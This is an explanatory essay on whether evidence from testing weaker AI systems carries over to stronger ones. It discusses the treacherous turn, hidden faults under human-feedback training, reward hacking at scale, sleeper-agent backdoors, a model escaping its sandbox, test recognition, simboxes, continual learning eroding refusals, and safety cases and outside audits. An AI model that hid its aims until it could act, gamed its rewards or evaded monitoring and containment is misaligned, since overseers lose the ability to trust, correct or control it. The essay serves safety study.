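The best-known reason to expect such a change in behaviour comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he called the treacherous turn, an AI with aims its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down, and acts on those aims only once it is strong enough to succeed. Until then, smarter systems do cause less trouble, so the test record keeps improving.

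The turn can happen without a sudden jump in ability. Suppose such a system would act once its chance of success passed 50%, and that this chance starts at 1% and doubles with each new model. The first six models, with chances of 1% to 32%, behave well, and the seventh, with a 64% chance, acts.

Bostrom also described a version without deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may at first have no better method than doing good work. Once it is capable enough, it may discover that it can achieve this goal better by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would have detected no deception.

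John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) added more ordinary ways for testing and repair to go wrong. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also write software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback hides problems in the same way, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to the judges.

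Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and judges can notice 80 of them. Training removes 56 of those completely, turns 20 into faults that judges can't notice, and leaves four unchanged. The judges see faults fall from 80 to four, a 95% improvement. The model is better, with 44 faults instead of 100, but its hidden faults have doubled from 20 to 40.

Other problems go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for them. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage and tests that it works, but never asks whether people could turn it into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that no laboratory test would have revealed, because it took decades of widespread use to appear.

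Wentworth argues that humanity would probably survive if iteration worked, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. His argument includes no estimate of how likely those cases are. He also treats iteration as either working or failing, although it can fix most of a system's faults and miss the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they compare testing an AI before deployment to testing whether a colleague would be a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. He knows that the townspeople can still overrule him, so the test is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

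A developer might test a weak AI by trying to fool it into believing it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled is a different AI from the one that will have a real opportunity. An AI that is told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail.

They also don't think that a large amount of evidence would settle the matter. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions across a huge range of cases, but an engineer who used it to send a payload at close to the speed of light would still get the wrong results. The advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

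Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to make a related point about repairs. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not fix the mistake. A developer who plans to retrain or roll back a dangerous system similarly needs the controls for doing so to keep working.

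The example also partly supports the other side, because Viking 1 worked for six years on Mars, where nobody could have tested it beforehand, before contact was lost. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood the relevant physics very well and still lost some missions, whereas nobody understands what happens inside an AI system nearly as well. If he is right, the main weakness is poor understanding, which becomes deadly when there is only one attempt.

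### Which premises the replies deny

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, replied to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity, and that there will be a first critical attempt. But he argues that researchers can learn a lot beforehand by building small models of alignment failures, working towards standards for understanding a model's internals, and studying deception before it becomes dangerous.

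Later experiments with planted faults support him on this point. Developers learned from them, without a catastrophe, that auditors often miss hidden aims.

Christiano also expects developers to keep training and testing systems as their abilities grow, so no method has to work across one very large jump in ability. Ten doublings increase ability about a thousandfold, but the developer can check for new problems after each one. These checks weaken the premise about changed behaviour but don't refute it, because in the treacherous turn example ability also doubled each time, and the first six checks found nothing.

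He responds to the idea of an AI lying in wait by arguing that training rewards impressive work, and so selects against systems that hide what they can do. This is a good reason to doubt that a system will hide its abilities for long. It gives less reason to doubt that a system will hide its aims, because it can do excellent work for years while waiting for an opportunity.

Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He also concedes that there may be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He thinks having only one critical attempt makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

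Yudkowsky's 2026 essay uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer the argument from gradual progress. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. So gradual progress helps only if warnings appear and developers have time to act on them. If developers need four months to find the root cause of a problem and a stronger model arrives every two months, two more models will have arrived by the time they find it. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, complained that OpenAI was releasing models too quickly, because less than a month had passed since GPT-6 Astra.

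Progress could also be gradual for years and then speed up. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes predictable improvement until AI systems can do research on their own, followed by a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Christiano expects AI to speed up safety research too. The outcome would then depend partly on which kind of research developers assign to AI and whether they can check the results.

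OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies instead on developers being able to pause or roll back a model that misbehaves, which in effect assumes that no failure is final. The company releases a model to a limited group, monitors it, learns from the failures and then expands access. It accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

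That was mostly true of the long-horizon model that OpenAI paused in 2026. The method would offer no protection against a system that could prevent a rollback, and OpenAI's leaders seem to recognise the problem. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in December 2026 that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They proposed limiting how far AI systems may surpass human abilities and adjusting the limits as confidence in safety methods grows. Developers who stay within such limits may never face the situation in the first premise, but this depends on agreement between competitors as well as on testing.

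A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that both sides expect some evidence to carry over and mostly disagree about how much. That seems right, and it means that measurements across models of different sizes should count for more than analogies with space probes or wars.

### How behaviour changes with scale

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt made an early study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained policies in simulations such as traffic control and pandemic response, using slightly wrong rewards, and varied the policies' abilities, for example by using larger neural networks. More capable policies often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt, with policies above a certain size switching to a different strategy.

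In one task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged into the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car before it joined, because merging slowed everyone else down. As an invented example, if merging slows all ten cars to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If one car stays still and the other nine drive at 100, the average is 90, so the reward is higher even though one car never joins the motorway.

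A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this. But the networks were small by today's standards, and the researchers deliberately chose flawed rewards. The study shows that abrupt changes can happen, but not how common they are in language models.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In the sleeper agents experiment, Hubinger and others found that backdoors were most persistent through safety training in their largest models. But the repairs that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found also worked on somewhat larger models, though these were still far weaker than a system that could overpower its makers. In He and colleagues' experiment, the most durable repair differed from model to model.

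Results from 2026 also show why a trend is hard to identify. GPT-6 Astra looked worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's simulations but better in OpenAI's, so extrapolating from each result alone would have led to opposite conclusions.

Some apparent jumps may come from gradual changes, such as the growing persistence that helped the long-horizon model escape its sandbox. If persistence grows steadily from one model to the next, the number of escapes can stay at zero for several models and then rise quickly. Developers might predict that rise if they measured how long each model keeps trying, but not if they counted only escapes.

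Developers already rely on evidence from smaller runs. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, since a fault found in a small run is much easier to fix. But the smaller runs could give false confidence if the large run crosses a threshold like the one in the motorway task.

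A developer could check how well such evidence carries over by forecasting a larger model's failure rates from those of smaller models, then comparing the forecast with the measured rates. Williams and colleagues did something similar for successive versions of ChatGPT. Accurate forecasts over several increases in scale would justify some confidence about the next increase, but much less about a system with a new kind of option, such as the ability to disable its own monitoring.

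### Testing capable agents in closed worlds

Another response to the pessimistic argument is to put capable agents in a simulated world where they can seize power without hurting anyone outside it. Developers could then watch a catastrophic failure, change the design and try again.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard proposed an early form of pre-deployment testing in which designers would simulate an agent's design before building it and inspect the futures the agent would try to bring about. The simulation wouldn't have to predict the real future accurately, because it is meant to show what the agent would aim for. If the agent aimed for a world that people would hate, the designers could reject the design.

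Jacob Cannell developed a more ambitious version in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for learning other agents' values or empowerment (their ability to shape their own future). Cannell wants to build agents with something like human empathy and raise them in closed, game-like worlds called simboxes. The agents would learn everything from inside their world, which would contain no computers and no mention of AI. Researchers would watch how the agents treat one another, keep the designs that produce altruistic agents, and repeat the process.

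Cannell's simulated worlds challenge the premise that developers can test only systems without the power to do serious harm, because an agent that becomes king of its simulated world can oppress everyone else in it. Cannell also partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's point about fooling weak systems, because an agent can be intelligent but ignorant. For example, a brilliant person who grew up in an isolated village might never suspect that computers exist.

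Results from a simbox may not carry over to the real world, because researchers would take the design and train a new agent with it on modern knowledge. That agent might turn out differently, just as a policy that keeps one simulated patient's blood glucose in range may fail with another. The bug-fixing agent would need to know what software is, and learning about software would also teach it about simulations. Today's language models already know about both from their training data, so developers can't place them in a simbox and expect them to be ignorant of either.

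Even agents raised in a simbox might work out that they are in a simulation. A simulation that uses little computing power leaves out detail, and intelligent agents may notice odd regularities in their world's behaviour. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of working it out, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will, and it can tell the others. Making the world more detailed lowers that chance but takes more computing power. Once agents suspect that someone is watching, the researchers face the same problem as with any other test that a model recognises.

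Simboxes seem most useful for finding bad designs. If a design repeatedly produces tyrants in a simple world, that is a strong reason not to use it in a complicated one. Good behaviour in the simple world is weaker evidence, because the agents never faced the options they would have in the real world.

### Systems that keep learning after release

A model already in use might become stronger by continuing to learn. Today's developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before its final tests and keep them the same until the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers what would happen if the weights kept changing as people used the model.

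This is called continual learning. It could let the bug-fixing agent learn a customer's coding conventions and stop repeating mistakes the customer had already corrected. But new learning can also overwrite what the agent learned in safety training, because both are stored in the same weights.

The Oxford piece describes how a model could come to refuse less often even if nobody attacks it. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as a security professional who needs to test a system. If the model learns from what satisfies its users, it may gradually learn to give in whenever somebody objects. It could also learn dangerous skills from legitimate conversations.

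Slow changes are hard to detect. Suppose a model complies with 0.1% of dangerous requests when it is released, and each week of learning raises that rate by a tenth. After six months, the rate is about 1.2%, twelve times the original rate. To detect the first week's change by the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 1.3 million test requests for each version. Detecting the whole six-month change would take fewer than 1,000. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could therefore miss a large change that a comparison with the original would reveal.

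The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require a model that keeps learning to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and require new tests if it moves too far. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts that encode safe behaviour separate from the parts that continue to learn. None of these methods is mature, and repeated testing could become training data that teaches the model to pass tests.

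The piece also suggests checking the model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. If researchers identified 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after each update, which would take much less work than testing millions of requests. But the model might keep those features and still learn another way to produce the harmful answer, so the developer would still need some tests of behaviour.

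Frontier models don't yet use continual learning at scale, and the Oxford piece puts it fairly far off by the standards of AI forecasts. A weaker version of the problem already exists, because an agent that keeps notes between tasks may behave differently after months of use even if its weights never change. This version is easier to fix because the developer can delete the notes.

### How a safety case puts the evidence together

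A developer who argues that old evidence applies to a new or changing system has to say what makes the two similar enough. A safety case is a way to set out that argument. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, each tied to a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). An argument about a coding agent in a sandbox may not hold for the same agent with access to a hospital's database.

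*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four kinds. The table applies each kind to the bug-fixing agent and adds a way greater ability could weaken it.

| Argument | What the developer might claim | How greater ability could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent fails at tasks that a serious attack would require | The next version may succeed, or the agent may be hiding its skill |
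| Control | The sandbox, permissions and monitor would stop an attack | The agent may find a gap that weaker agents missed |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could attack but wouldn't | It may behave differently when the opportunity is real |
| Deference to AI advisers | A credible AI adviser judges the agent to be safe | The developer needs good reasons to trust the adviser too |

Tests can give fairly direct support to the argument that a system is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm. Once a system is capable of serious harm, the developer has to rely more on arguments that it is controlled or trustworthy, and distribution shift and evaluation awareness are worse problems for those arguments.

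Combining arguments can greatly reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. Suppose a developer has one argument based on control and another based on trustworthiness, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But both may depend on the assumption that the model didn't recognise the tests. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and both arguments fail without it, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%. Adding a third argument that depends on it in the same way wouldn't bring the chance that all three are wrong below 5%.

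A long chain of reasoning has the opposite weakness. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. Estimating the probability of each assumption still helps the developer decide which to test first, which a single overall test score can't do.

Anthropic has published hypothetical safety cases that state such assumptions. In them, developers can't show that their model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. They also can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is then not enough, so the developers have to argue for safety in some other way.

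OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training itself, where the Hugging Face attack began. Its guidelines focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further work. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and be able to pause a run automatically.

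The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by the public. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability. In giving this reason, OpenAI concedes much of the pessimists' premise about changed behaviour.

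thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that even following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, which is also the weakness in Wentworth's fusion generator example. He would also like an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help with weaker models in particular, because their failed attempts may be the only warning of what a stronger one will achieve.

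By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the world. This order makes sense, but OpenAI then has to use evidence from the sandbox to justify giving the model options it didn't have there.

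Altman and Brockman's December proposals would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of ability. According to InfoCom, they want the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as ability grows. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

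Perplexity has the advantage of changing fairly smoothly, but it can miss the changes that matter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity while one is much better at escaping a sandbox. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

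### Outside checks on the tests

A developer's safety case is more convincing if someone with less at stake in the release has examined it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to do some of this outside examination at OpenAI in a six-week pilot due to start in early December 2026. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will study how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

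The staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to the models' full written reasoning. They can read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and they can run some of their own tests. This access is much more than outsiders usually get, and it could show whether OpenAI's graders miss failures or whether its scenarios are too easy to recognise.

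Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive an unredacted version of the report.

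The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. Those results could be the most informative about how behaviour changes with ability, since a company usually has its strongest models before anyone else does. A finding about a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack would reach the board's committee, but not the public or other developers who might be about to train a similar model.
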